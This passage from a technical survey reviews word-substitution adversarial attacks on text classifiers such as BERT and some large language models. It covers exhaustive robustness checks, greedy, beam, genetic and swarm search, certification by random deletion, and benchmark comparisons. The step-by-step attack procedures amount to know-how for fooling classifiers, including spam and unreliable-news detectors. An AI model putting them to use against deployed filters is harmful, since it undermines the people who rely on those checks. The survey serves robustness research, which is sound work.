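Yang and colleagues ran this check on 200 sampled texts from each of three datasets, against BERT and an older recurrent network. Each word had at most five substitutes, drawn from HowNet and filtered by embedding similarity. The table shows the share of texts for which substituting up to the given number of words could not change the label.

| Dataset and model | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
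|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, recurrent network | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| MR, BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB, recurrent network | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | not run |
| IMDB, BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not run |
| SNLI, recurrent network | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| SNLI, BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The program certified BERT as safe on 61.52% of the IMDB reviews at a radius of three words. Each certificate took an average of 6,448 seconds, or about 1 hour and 47 minutes. When a review had an adversarial example within three words, the program found it in about 8 seconds. Proofs take longer because they have to cover every text within the radius, while the search can stop at the first failure. If the program has access to the model's gradients, it can test the most sensitive words first, which speeds up finding failures but not proving safety.

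A high certified share may partly reflect a small search space. On SNLI, where the attacker could alter only one short sentence of each pair, BERT's certificates at a radius of four took 0.04 seconds on average to compute. Those sentences probably had very few words with any substitutes.

In the exhaustive tests on MR, changes of up to four words fooled BERT on 67.5% of the sampled reviews. In a separate test, TextFooler succeeded on only 33.8%, even though it could change up to a quarter of the words, or five in an average review. The samples and limits were not identical, but TextFooler clearly failed on many vulnerable texts.

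### Giving up the guarantee for speed

For long texts, Yang and colleagues use a faster method they call pseudo-dynamic programming. It starts with a pool that contains only the original text. At each word position in turn, it combines every text in the pool with every candidate for that word, including the original word. If the pool could grow without limit, it would eventually contain every text in the search space, and the method would be certain to find a minimal edit. To be practical, the method keeps only the $K$ texts with the lowest scores for the correct label, which removes the guarantee.

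The order of positions matters because the method stops as soon as the pool contains an adversarial example. To choose the next position, it draws some texts from the pool at random, favouring those with low scores for the correct label. It tries every candidate at each remaining position in those texts and picks the position that produces the lowest score. Because the draw is random, two runs can process the words in different orders and return different texts.

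In the three-word example, a pool of two texts is too small to find the two-word edit. The method visits A first, so the pool contains the original text and the text with A swapped. If it visits C next, the pool grows to four texts, with scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.60. With $K=2$, the method drops the text with only C swapped (0.81), so it can no longer reach the edit that swaps only B and C, and it ends with three swaps. With $K=3$, it keeps that text and finds the two-word edit in the last step. Visiting B before C does not change the result for either pool size.

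Although the method can miss the minimum, it did better than both attacks that Yang and colleagues compared it with, TextFooler and a particle swarm attack. The particle swarm attack moves a population of texts through the search space partly at random. All three used the same candidate sets. The table shows each attack's success rate against BERT, followed by the average share of words changed.

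| Dataset | Pseudo-dynamic programming | Particle swarm | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.9%, 2.87% | 87.1%, 4.31% | 71.4%, 8.47% |
| MR | 65.0%, 11.80% | 60.7%, 12.10% | 33.8%, 13.96% |
| SNLI | 84.5%, 15.09% | 58.7%, 16.10% | 63.6%, 15.83% |

On IMDB, the method changed 4.52 words per review on average. It used fewer changes than both rivals on 498 of the 899 reviews where it succeeded, and neither rival ever used fewer. On MR, it beat both rivals on only 30 texts, since a short review that needs two changes leaves little room for improvement.

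These results also narrow down the robustness radius. An adversarial example with five changes proves that the radius is at most four, and an exhaustive check that finds none with three or fewer changes proves that it is at least three. If the two limits are equal, the radius is known exactly.

*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that changes few words but does not prove that the number is the minimum. It begins with a greedy attack, then restores the original words one by one, starting with the least important. After each restoration, a genetic algorithm looks for new substitutes at the positions that remain changed. When the genetic algorithm fails, the attack stops and returns the last text that worked. It changed 2.3% of words in IMDB reviews, compared with 8.7% for TextFooler.

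That is a large improvement, but the attack would fail on the three-word example. The greedy stage swaps all three words. The attack then restores C, which has the smallest effect alone, and looks for a solution that swaps only A and B. None exists, so it stops and returns three swaps without trying to restore A.

### A guarantee for greedy search

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied how far an attacker can raise the score of a chosen wrong label by changing at most $m$ words. They proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, even for some mathematically simple classifiers. But greedy search is guaranteed to get reasonably close if the effect of the changes is submodular, which means that a change never adds more to the score when other words have changed too.

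Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set $S$. The function is submodular if, whenever $X$ is a subset of $Y$ and the word $x$ is outside $Y$,

$$f(X\cup\{x\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{x\})-f(Y).$$

Greedy search then achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with $m$ changes.

The three-word example violates this condition. Swapping C adds 0.09 to the wrong label's score when nothing else has changed, but 0.35 when B has already changed. Real texts can violate it too, such as the review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful".

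Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the score, not the number of edits. The invented scores for the correct label can be changed to 0.65 for A, 0.68 for B or C, 0.54 for A with either of them, 0.46 for B and C, and 0.43 for all three, so that the gains diminish as the condition requires. Greedy search still starts with A and needs three swaps, although swapping only B and C would be enough. After two swaps it has lowered the score by 0.36 out of a possible 0.44, which is 82% of the best result and well within the guarantee, but the label hasn't changed.

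Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for only two kinds of simplified network. One is a convolutional network without dropout (randomly switching off units) or softmax (turning raw scores into probabilities). The other is a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number. So the proofs don't cover BERT or current language models. Lei and colleagues' practical attack relies less on submodularity. It uses gradients to pick several words at once, then tries replacements for them together, so it can find pairs like B and C.

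### How common adversarial texts are

The counting problem is the hardest of the four, but random sampling gives an approximate answer. Yang and colleagues define a robustness score as the share of texts within a given radius that the model still labels correctly:

$$PR=\frac{|\{X'\in\Omega_r(X): F(X')=y\}|}{|\Omega_r(X)|},$$

where $y$ is the correct label. They draw $N$ texts uniformly from $\Omega_r(X)$ and use the share that the model gets right as an estimate of $PR$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from the true average, gives the sample size. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true share, except with a probability of at most $\delta$, if

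$$N>\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Yang and colleagues chose $\epsilon=0.025$ and $\delta=0.005$, for which the formula requires 4,794 texts. They drew 5,000. The size of the search space doesn't appear in the formula, so 5,000 texts are enough whether the space contains a million texts or $10^{31}$. Halving $\epsilon$ for greater precision quadruples the required sample.

They set the radius to a quarter of each text's length and scored 1,000 texts per dataset. With BERT, 90.66% of IMDB reviews scored above 0.9, meaning that a random change to one of these reviews would leave the label correct more than nine times in ten. Yet their attack had fooled the same model on 89.9% of reviews.

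The two figures are compatible because an attack needs only one successful variant. The 20-word sentence with 5 substitutes per word has 147,350 variants with one to three changes. If 100 of these fool the classifier, an attacker who searches well can find one, while random picks will succeed less than once in 1,400 tries. If both of Yang and colleagues' percentages applied to the same reviews, at least 80% of the reviews would be open to attack but resistant to most random changes.

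Sampling cannot replace an exhaustive check. If one text in a million is adversarial, 5,000 draws will miss every adversarial text 99.5% of the time. Finding none in the sample shows only that the adversarial share is probably below 2.5%, which could still be trillions of texts in a large search space.

Uniform sampling also favours heavily altered texts because there are many more of them. For the 20-word sentence, a radius of a quarter of the length allows up to five word changes, and about 94% of the texts within it have exactly five. The score therefore depends little on the one-word and two-word changes that a careful attacker would prefer.

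Yang and colleagues use the scores to explain why BERT works well in ordinary use but is easy to attack. Their argument assumes that people choose among synonyms roughly at random. Real writers choose words to fit the context and often share habits, so the true error rate on natural wording could be higher or lower. The scores are still useful for comparing models under the same random changes. On MR, 90.97% of texts scored above 0.9 with BERT, compared with 79.22% with the recurrent network.

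### Safe distances in embedding space

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measures how far a text moves in embedding space instead of counting changed words. The maximal safe radius is the distance from a text to the nearest point at which the label changes. This distance doesn't translate into an edit count, because replacing one word with a distant one can move a text further than replacing three words with close neighbours.

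Computing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial text is NP-hard, so the method computes an upper and a lower limit. Any adversarial text gives an upper limit, and the method finds one with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of one-word changes, two-word changes and so on, and concentrates on the branches that most reduce the model's confidence. For the lower limit, the method draws a box around the text's position in embedding space and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs the network could produce from points inside it. If the original label scores highest across the whole range, no text in the box is adversarial.

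For some IMDB reviews, this lower limit was larger than the diameter of the embedding space, so replacing a single word could not change the label, even if the new word was unrelated or ungrammatical. This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only five listed synonyms, but it holds for a small convolutional network whose embedding captured little beyond emotional tone. La Malfa and colleagues also considered only 100 words of each review.

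Boxes tend to make the lower limit too low because most points inside a box match no real word, yet the calculation cannot certify the text if any of those points might change the label. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to interval bound propagation, a related method that also passes ranges of values through a network.

Some recent work trains networks so that such limits become tighter. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, calculate upper limits on a network's first and second derivatives, which describe how quickly its output changes and how quickly that rate itself changes. If $M$ holds the limits on the first derivatives and $H$ those on the second, then moving the input $x$ by $\delta$ changes the $i$-th output by at most

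$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\frac12\sum_{j,k}H_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

Training penalises large values of $M$ and $H$. The second sum matters for pairs like B and C, whose joint effect exceeds their separate effects combined.

The paper's introduction reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic. The results section shows that this is the measured accuracy of a convolutional network under a particle swarm attack. A better search might lower it, whereas a certificate would hold against every attack in the search space. The figure also covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered text was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. About 57% of all texts would therefore be both classified correctly and resistant to the attack.

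Many certification methods still have difficulty handling larger numbers of edits. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report that one earlier method works well only up to two substitutions.

### Certificates from random deletions

Another approach, called randomised smoothing, uses only the model's outputs, so it can be used with large models. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes thousands of copies of a text and randomly deletes most of the words from each one. The model classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

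The guarantee comes from the fact that an altered word usually disappears. With a deletion rate of $p=0.9$, one substituted word is missing from 90% of the copies, and $r$ substituted words are all missing from a share $p^r$. Those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack, so each label's share of the vote can move by at most $1-p^r$. Let $\mu_1$ be a cautious low estimate of the winner's share and $\mu_2$ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. The winner cannot change as long as

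$$1-p^r\le\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}.$$

The largest $r$ that satisfies this is the certified radius. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds when the attacker inserts or deletes words. This matters because a certificate that covers only substitutions no longer applies once the attacker inserts a single word.

With RoBERTa as the underlying model, the median certified radius was two edits for IMDB reviews and AG News articles. It was between six and eight for spam detection and two datasets of unreliable news. The deletion rate limits how many edits can be certified. At 90%, the formula cannot certify more than six edits even if every copy gets the same label, and the medians for spam and one of the news datasets had reached that limit. A higher deletion rate raises the limit but leaves less text for the model to classify.

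These certificates cover any replacement word, while those from exhaustive checking cover only words on a list. But they hold with only 95% confidence, because random copies can be unrepresentative, and they apply to the voting procedure, not to the original model. Voting on fragments lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 93.47% to 88.26%.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to large language models. A language model first shortens the input to a fixed number of important words. The program then randomly replaces some of these with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group. A vote over the target model's outputs for the remaining texts decides the result.

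The shortening and grouping steps both weaken the guarantee. The certified radius counts changes to the shortened input, but an attacker edits the full text and may influence which words survive the shortening. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping enlarges the radius if it raises the winning label's share of the vote, but they assume this rise and don't prove that grouping will produce it. Discarding texts that would have voted for another label makes a model look more stable, but this is justified only if those texts had a different meaning.

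### The smallest change that breaks a prompt

Exhaustive search in order of size also works on language models that write free text, if a program can recognise a failure. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, applied it to 900 descriptions of Java programming tasks. They replaced words with their nearest neighbours in an embedding, sorted the altered descriptions by distance from the original, and sent them to the model one at a time until it wrote a program that behaved differently from its program for the original description.

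They prove that this first failure is the closest one if the list contains every allowed description up to that distance. They concede that researchers can check this condition only informally.

The first failure came after 2 to 3 word changes on average and took fewer than 17 queries per task. The models were Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, all several generations old by 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

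The number of changed words also depended on how the researchers measured distance. Gemini Pro's first failures had 2.73 changed words on average when a language model scored the similarity of the descriptions, and 1.33 when the researchers sorted by the number of word edits. With similarity scores, the search may try a description with three subtle changes before one with a single crude change.

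Some of the altered descriptions made little sense. In one example from Paul and colleagues, the program must replace "a specified protagonist while another character". A model that writes a different program has not necessarily made a mistake, because the task has changed or become unclear. The researchers include such wording on purpose, since real users also write clumsy prompts, but many of the failures may therefore not be adversarial examples.

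### What the proof depends on

A minimal edit is minimal only within its search space. If word A in the three-word example had a second substitute that gave a score of 0.48, the minimal edit would shrink from two words to one and the robustness radius would fall from one to zero, even though the model had not changed. Similarly, BERT's certificates on IMDB cover at most five substitutes per word, so an attacker with a larger thesaurus may find a sixth that works. As Bouri and colleagues point out, many certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms, which is often unrealistic.

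Counting words also treats all replacements as equally large, so changing "good" to "bad" counts the same as changing "good" to "fine". An exhaustive search will return either change before it tries replacing two words with harmless synonyms, unless the candidate sets already exclude replacements that alter the meaning.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows that an attack with the fewest possible edits can still change a text's meaning. The original review begins "A good film with a solid pedigree". TextFooler changed five words to fool the classifier, while their attack changed only one, replacing "good" with "harmless". No successful attack could use fewer edits, but calling a film harmless is much weaker praise than calling it good. Two changes that preserved the praise would have made a better adversarial example.

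## Genetic and swarm search compared with greedy and beam search

Greedy and beam search never return to a text they have dropped, so either can discard the start of a better edit. Genetic and swarm searches keep a larger population of altered texts, usually 60, and combine words from different ones. A replacement that looks unpromising alone can survive in one text until the search pairs it with another replacement. Genetic and swarm searches both make many random draws.

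### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, borrowed the idea of natural selection, in which fitter members of a population have more offspring. Their attack repeatedly calls a routine named Perturb, which changes one word of a text:

1. Pick a word (random draw). Words with more close neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings have a higher chance.
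2. Take the word's eight nearest neighbours and keep the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the context.
3. Try each of the four on the target model and keep the one that gives the highest score for the wrong label the attacker wants.

Chance decides which word changes, but not what replaces it. The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. Call Perturb 60 times on the original text (random draws inside Perturb). This gives a first generation of 60 texts with one changed word each.
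2. Score each text by the probability of the wrong label, called its fitness. If the fittest text gets the wrong label, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise copy the fittest text into the next generation.
4. Fill each of the other 59 places with a child. Pick two parents, with a chance proportional to fitness (random draw). Take each word from one parent or the other with equal probability (random draw for every word). Then call Perturb on the child (random draw).
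5. Go back to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

TextAttack's version adds one more random choice. If a child breaks a constraint, the program mixes the parents again, up to 20 times. If every attempt fails, it replaces the child with one of the parents, picked at random.

In the three-word example from the previous section, this procedure can add an unnecessary edit. Swapping B and C is enough to change the label, and swapping A as well lowers the correct label's score a little further. Suppose no word can change twice. In the second generation, a child can inherit the B swap from one parent and the C swap from the other, and Perturb then swaps A. Among 59 children, at least one such text is almost certain. The generation will almost certainly also contain a text with only B and C swapped, but the attack returns the text with the highest score for the wrong label, which has all three swaps.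 Beam search avoids this because it adds one swap per step and stops at the first success.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on a recurrent network that classified IMDB reviews of up to 100 words. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average, with a limit of 20%. As a baseline, they applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text. This succeeded on 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words. They attribute the difference to the population. But the baseline also chose which words to change at random, so the test doesn't show that a population beats a greedy search that chooses them well.

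### The swarm attack

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) adapted particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocking birds. Each particle is an altered text, and each word in it has a velocity, a number that controls how readily the word changes. The program stores the best text each particle has reached and the best reached by any particle.

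1. Create 60 particles by changing one word of the original in each (random draw). Give every word a starting velocity between −1 and 1 (random draw).
2. Score the texts and update the records of the best ones. Stop if any text gets the wrong label.
3. Recalculate the velocities by a fixed formula.
4. Decide whether the particle moves towards its own best text (random draw). If it does, decide for each word whether to copy it from that text (random draw for every word).
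5. Do the same with the best text of the whole swarm (random draws).
6. Decide whether to change one more word (random draw), and which (random draw). Go back to step 2, for at most 20 rounds.

The probability of moving towards the particle's own best text falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the rounds, and the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore spread out early and gather later. Zang and colleagues give the velocity $v_d$ of the $d$-th word as

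$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\left[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\right],$$

where $x_d$ is the particle's current word, $p_d$ the word in its own best text and $g_d$ the word in the swarm's best. The weight $\omega$ also falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The function $I$ is 1 if its two words match and −1 if they differ. The chance of copying a word is $1/(1+e^{-v_d})$.

As printed, the formula lowers the velocity where the particle's word differs from the best text's, so the particle becomes less likely to copy the words it lacks. TextAttack's code uses the opposite sign, presumably as Zang and colleagues intended. It also sets the maximum velocity to 3 instead of 1, which widens the range of copying probabilities from 27–73% to 5–95% for velocities within these limits, so the two versions can behave quite differently.

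The probability of the extra change in step 6 is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\,\frac{E}{D}\right),$$

where $E$ is the edit count and $D$ the number of words. It is 80% when a tenth of the words differ from the original and zero once half of them do. Apart from an overall cap on changed words, no other step in either attack discourages edits.

To pick the extra change, TextAttack's swarm search tests every substitute for every word. It keeps the best substitute at each position and picks one of these at random, favouring those that raise the score most. The number of queries therefore grows with the length of the text as well as with the number of substitutes, particles and rounds. For a 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, a swarm of 60 particles needs up to about 240,000 queries over 20 rounds. The genetic attack changes one random word at a time and needs about 12,000, whatever the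 length of the text. Beam search of width eight needs at most about 15,400 for the same sentence.

### Why search methods must share a search space

Zang and colleagues introduced new substitutes along with their new search. They used HowNet, which supplied 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, compared with three or four from WordNet. Because they also tested the parts in other combinations, a reader can separate the two effects. These are success rates against BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences:

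| Substitutes | Greedy search (PWWS) | Swarm search |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 64.6% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 74.8% | 91.2% |

The complete swarm attack beats the complete PWWS attack by 26.6 points. About 16 points come from the search and about 10 from the larger candidate sets. Comparing only the two complete attacks could easily lead readers to credit the search with the whole difference.

Some of their other results are harder to use. The success rates for swarm search with embedding-based substitutes are identical, to the last digit, to those for genetic search with HowNet substitutes in all six tests, so at least one set is probably a copying error. They also did not compare the attacks by number of queries.

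Yoo and colleagues found that such mixed comparisons were common. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler, which filtered texts with a sentence encoder, with the genetic attack, which filtered them with a language model. Yoo and colleagues also criticise a sampling attack because its inventors claimed it was better than the genetic attack, even though only the genetic attack had a constraint on meaning. They could not replicate the sampling attack's results.

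Two methods may search different spaces even with the same candidate sets. In the original genetic and swarm programs, mixing two texts could break the constraints, and the programs did not check for this. Yoo and colleagues added the check before comparing these programs with other methods.

### The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues

The benchmark used three search spaces, all of which required a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. The first took substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore compares two texts word by word using BERT's vectors. The second took substitutes from HowNet and added only the same BERTScore requirement. The third took them from WordNet and required a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9. No method could change a stop word or change the same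 word twice.

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short film reviews from the MR dataset. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, for a total of 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space. The table shows results for BERT on Yelp with embedding-based substitutes. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

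| Search | Deterministic? | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | no | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.61% |
| Beam, width 8 | yes | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% |
| Full greedy | yes | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% |
| Genetic | no | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.06% |
| Deletion ranking | yes | 33.7% | 189 | 6.85% |

The search space affected success rates more than the search method did. With HowNet substitutes, the deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of the same reviews, nearly twice the rate of swarm search with embedding-based substitutes. A weak search method could therefore look like the best one in a comparison if it were given a looser search space than the others.

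Across all 15 combinations, swarm search's average success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with width eight. Nearly all of that advantage came from the long Yelp reviews. On the nine combinations with short texts, the average difference was 0.1 points. Yoo and colleagues calculate that swarm search used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search on average without one extreme case, and 10.8 times as many with it.

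On Yelp, the swarm's extra 4.5 points in the table could come from better search or from more queries. A beam of about 29 texts would have used roughly as many queries as the swarm, but Yoo and colleagues did not test one. Widening the beam from four to eight nearly doubled the queries and raised success by only 0.7 points, so an even wider beam might not have matched the swarm's success.

Genetic search did worse than Yoo and colleagues' recommendations would require. It used more queries than the eight-text beam in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. It succeeded more often than full greedy search in all nine short-text combinations, but less often in five of the six on Yelp, even though it made several times as many queries. A likely reason is that the genetic attack picks words without regard to how much they affect the model's prediction. In a short sentence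 it will soon reach the important ones by chance, but a long review contains many more words that make no difference.

On average, full greedy search came within 2.1 points of beam search with a width of eight. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the effects of word changes on models such as BERT may be approximately submodular, the condition under which greedy search has a guarantee. That would help to explain the small gap.

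How the methods compare also depends on how many queries an attacker can make. On Yelp and MR, ranked attacks did best with few queries, full greedy and beam search overtook them with more, and the population methods lagged behind. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranked attack for longer ones. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam or swarm search for long texts as well.

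These results date from 2020 and come from small classifiers that were much weaker than the language models of the following years. They are good evidence of how the search methods behave in a fixed space, but weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed against current models.

### Comparing edits on the same texts

Yoo and colleagues calculated the column on changed words using only the texts that every method had attacked successfully. Otherwise, a strong attack would seem to change too many words because it also succeeds on difficult texts that need more changes. For example, a weak attack might fool a classifier on 30 easy texts by changing one word in each. A stronger attack might do the same and also succeed on 20 hard texts by changing five words in each. It would average 2.6 changed words per text, even though it changed no more words than the weak attack on the 30 texts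 where both succeeded.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021), a later rerun of part of the benchmark, seems to show this effect. It does not mention limiting its averages to shared texts. On MR with embedding-based substitutes, its eight-text beam changed 10.1% of words, while full greedy search changed 9.6%. In Yoo and colleagues' comparison on shared texts, the beam changed 7.22% and greedy search 7.25%. The beam succeeded on more reviews in both studies, and the additional ones probably needed more changes.

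Comparing methods only on texts that all of them attack successfully restricts the results to texts that are easy enough for the weakest method. On Yelp with embedding-based substitutes, these are less than a third of the reviews. The figures don't show which method would need the fewest edits on the rest.

### The effect of randomness alone

The table can't isolate the effect of the random draws in swarm and genetic searches, because these searches also differ from ranked greedy attacks in many other ways. Yoo and colleagues' greedy attack in random order is a cleaner test of randomness, because it differs from the ranked attack only in how it chooses the next word.

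For BERT on Yelp with embedding-based substitutes, its success rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than the deletion ranking's, and it changed about a fifth more words. But it used only 61 queries instead of 189, so it did better when the attacker could make only a few.

Across models and datasets, replacing words in random order reduced the success rate by an average of 9.1 points with HowNet substitutes, 1.4 with embedding-based ones and 0.5 with WordNet. The drop may be largest with HowNet because its substitutes can be further from the original word, so a few replacements of unimportant words could use up most of the change that BERTScore allows for the whole text.

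Randomness alone therefore made the attack less successful. The swarm's high success rate on Yelp must come from scoring its random texts, keeping the best, combining their words, and making about 330 times as many queries as the random-order attack.

Berger and colleagues picked both the word and its substitute at random. Their attack tried one substitute per word and kept it if it helped. Under the same tight embedding constraints, it succeeded on 11.5% of film reviews with about five queries, while full greedy search reached 20.6% with 35. When the attack could keep sampling and return to words it had already changed, its success rate rose to 17.3% with 15 queries. Swarm search needed about 2,456 queries to reach 22.0%.

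They attribute this to a shortage of substitutes. At a similarity of 0.9, the average word in the embedding has only 0.72 neighbours, even before the other constraints remove some of them. A random choice among so few is unlikely to be a bad one. When they removed the constraints, every search method succeeded nearly every time, and continued random drawing succeeded 98.7% of the time. They conclude that these benchmark tasks cannot properly test search methods because the constraints are too strict and the models too easy to fool.

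That conclusion fits the embedding space, but Berger and colleagues did not test the HowNet space, where the choice of search made a large difference. In Yoo and colleagues' attacks on BERT with film reviews, deletion ranking succeeded on 53.6% of texts and the eight-text beam on 81.2%. Even without constraints, success rates don't reflect how many words each search changes. Continued random drawing changed 37.5% of the words in a film review, while beam search changed 8.9%.

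### One run per method

A fair comparison of stochastic attacks needs results from several seeds. Genetic and swarm search therefore need repeated runs, while greedy and beam search do not if the model is stable. Yoo and colleagues give one success rate for each method in each combination and mention neither seeds nor repeated runs.

Berger and colleagues repeated their own random attacks and found that the greedy attack in random order had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on film reviews and 0.1 on SNLI. They don't report a standard deviation for genetic or swarm search. If those searches vary by a similar amount, swarm search would keep its 4.5-point lead over beam search on Yelp, but which of the two does better on short texts could easily change from run to run.

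Their rerun can't be used to estimate the random variation in genetic search. On film reviews with embedding-based substitutes, greedy and beam search reproduced Yoo and colleagues' success rates exactly, as deterministic methods should. Genetic search's success rate fell from 21.8% to 19.4%, or by 12 reviews out of 500, and swarm search's rose by 0.2 points. But the genetic attack's queries also rose from 516 to 2,659, which suggests that the software had changed. The success rate of the greedy attack that ranks words as PWWS does also fell by 2.4 points, even though that attack makes no random draws.

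### GAversary and mismatched search spaces

Six years after the benchmark, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presented GAversary, a genetic attack that again changed both the search and the search space. GAversary stores each altered text as a list of word changes. To create each member of the starting population, it changes a randomly chosen word five times. It then picks parents at random, favouring fitter ones, and gives each of their changes a 50% chance of passing to the child.

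To change a word, GAversary picks one at random and hides it. It estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on each side and takes the words with the closest embeddings as candidates. It then chooses among them using the target model's scores.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack that uses the target model's gradients to rank words and takes substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings. The table shows their results against BERT on film reviews (MR) and news articles (AG-News).

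| Measure | GAversary | BAE | A2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR: accuracy after attack (84.2% before) | 19.5% | 36.5% | 59.8% |
| MR: words changed | 20.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| MR: queries | 133 | 63 | 18 |
| AG-News: accuracy after attack (95.1% before) | 73.2% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| AG-News: words changed | 12.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| AG-News: queries | 218 | 123 | 27 |

GAversary reduced accuracy the most in all six tests, which also included two older kinds of network. On film reviews, it cut the accuracy of one of these older networks from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%.

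The attacks have different search spaces. GAversary does not constrain part of speech or similarity to the original, whereas BAE filters its candidates by both. The three attacks also get their substitutes from different sources. GAversary's higher success could therefore come from its genetic search, its freer choice of words or both. Singh and colleagues could have separated these effects by running the genetic search under BAE's constraints, or a greedy search with GAversary's candidates. They report neither test, although they built GAversary within TextAttack, where such components are relatively easy to swap.

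The large number of edits may also result from GAversary's design. A starting text can already contain five changes. Two parents with five changes at different positions produce a child with about five on average, and mutation usually adds another. GAversary's reported edits are close to this, with about four words changed in a 20-word film review and five in a 43-word news article. Because it doesn't begin with one-word changes, it can easily miss a smaller edit that would have worked.

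Without these constraints, GAversary changed "over the screen" to "over per screen" and "dramatic" to "whopping". But filters alone don't guarantee good text. BAE and A2T also made poor replacements, and BAE changed "tears" to "greed".

Singh and colleagues also give two different population sizes, 60 in the text and 20 in the table of settings. They report no repeated runs, so the paper doesn't show how much GAversary's results depend on the random seed.

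### Evidence from large language models

There seems to be no published comparison of genetic and swarm search with greedy and beam search on large language models using the same set of word substitutions. Studies of these models often use older attacks with their original search methods. For example, *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests language models that review scientific papers, using TextFooler and BERT-Attack with their usual greedy ranking. *TROPT* (2026) compares many search methods on language models under the same compute limit, but those methods look for token strings that trigger a chosen output, not synonyms that preserve a text's meaning.

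Applying the population methods to such models would take many queries, about 20 million for 1,000 successful attacks at the swarm's average on Yelp reviews. Both methods also need a numerical score from the target to identify which altered texts are improving, and a model that returns only text doesn't provide one directly.

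## Sampling edits from a probability distribution

Genetic and swarm attacks draw at random, but their designers never specify how probable each altered text should be. A sampling attack specifies these probabilities by giving every text a weight, which might be high if the text reads well and fools the target model. It then tries to draw texts in proportion to their weights. Drawing directly would require adding up the weights of the whole search space, which is impossible when it contains $10^{20}$ texts.

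### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which physicists introduced in 1953, avoids the sum by moving through the space in small steps. The user supplies a target distribution $\pi(x)$, the weight of each text $x$, and a proposal $g(x'\mid x)$, the probability that the program suggests text $x'$ when it is at text $x$. A proposal might replace a random word with a random synonym. The program accepts the suggestion with probability

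$$\alpha(x'\mid x)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

and otherwise stays at $x$ for that step. The formula needs only the ratio of two weights, so the sum over all texts cancels out.

The invented review "A dull script wastes a gifted cast" can illustrate the arithmetic. The classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 0.04 for the original and 0.26 after "misuses" replaced "wastes". Let a text's weight be this probability times the text's probability under a language model, and suppose that the language model finds the original ten times as probable as the altered version. The weights are then $10\times0.04=0.40$ and $1\times0.26=0.26$. If the program suggests "misuses" with probability 0.4 and suggests the way back with probability 0.2, then

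$$\alpha=\frac{0.26\times0.2}{0.40\times0.4}=0.325.$$

The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and makes the change if the number is below 0.325. For the reverse change, the ratio is about 3.1, so the program always accepts it.

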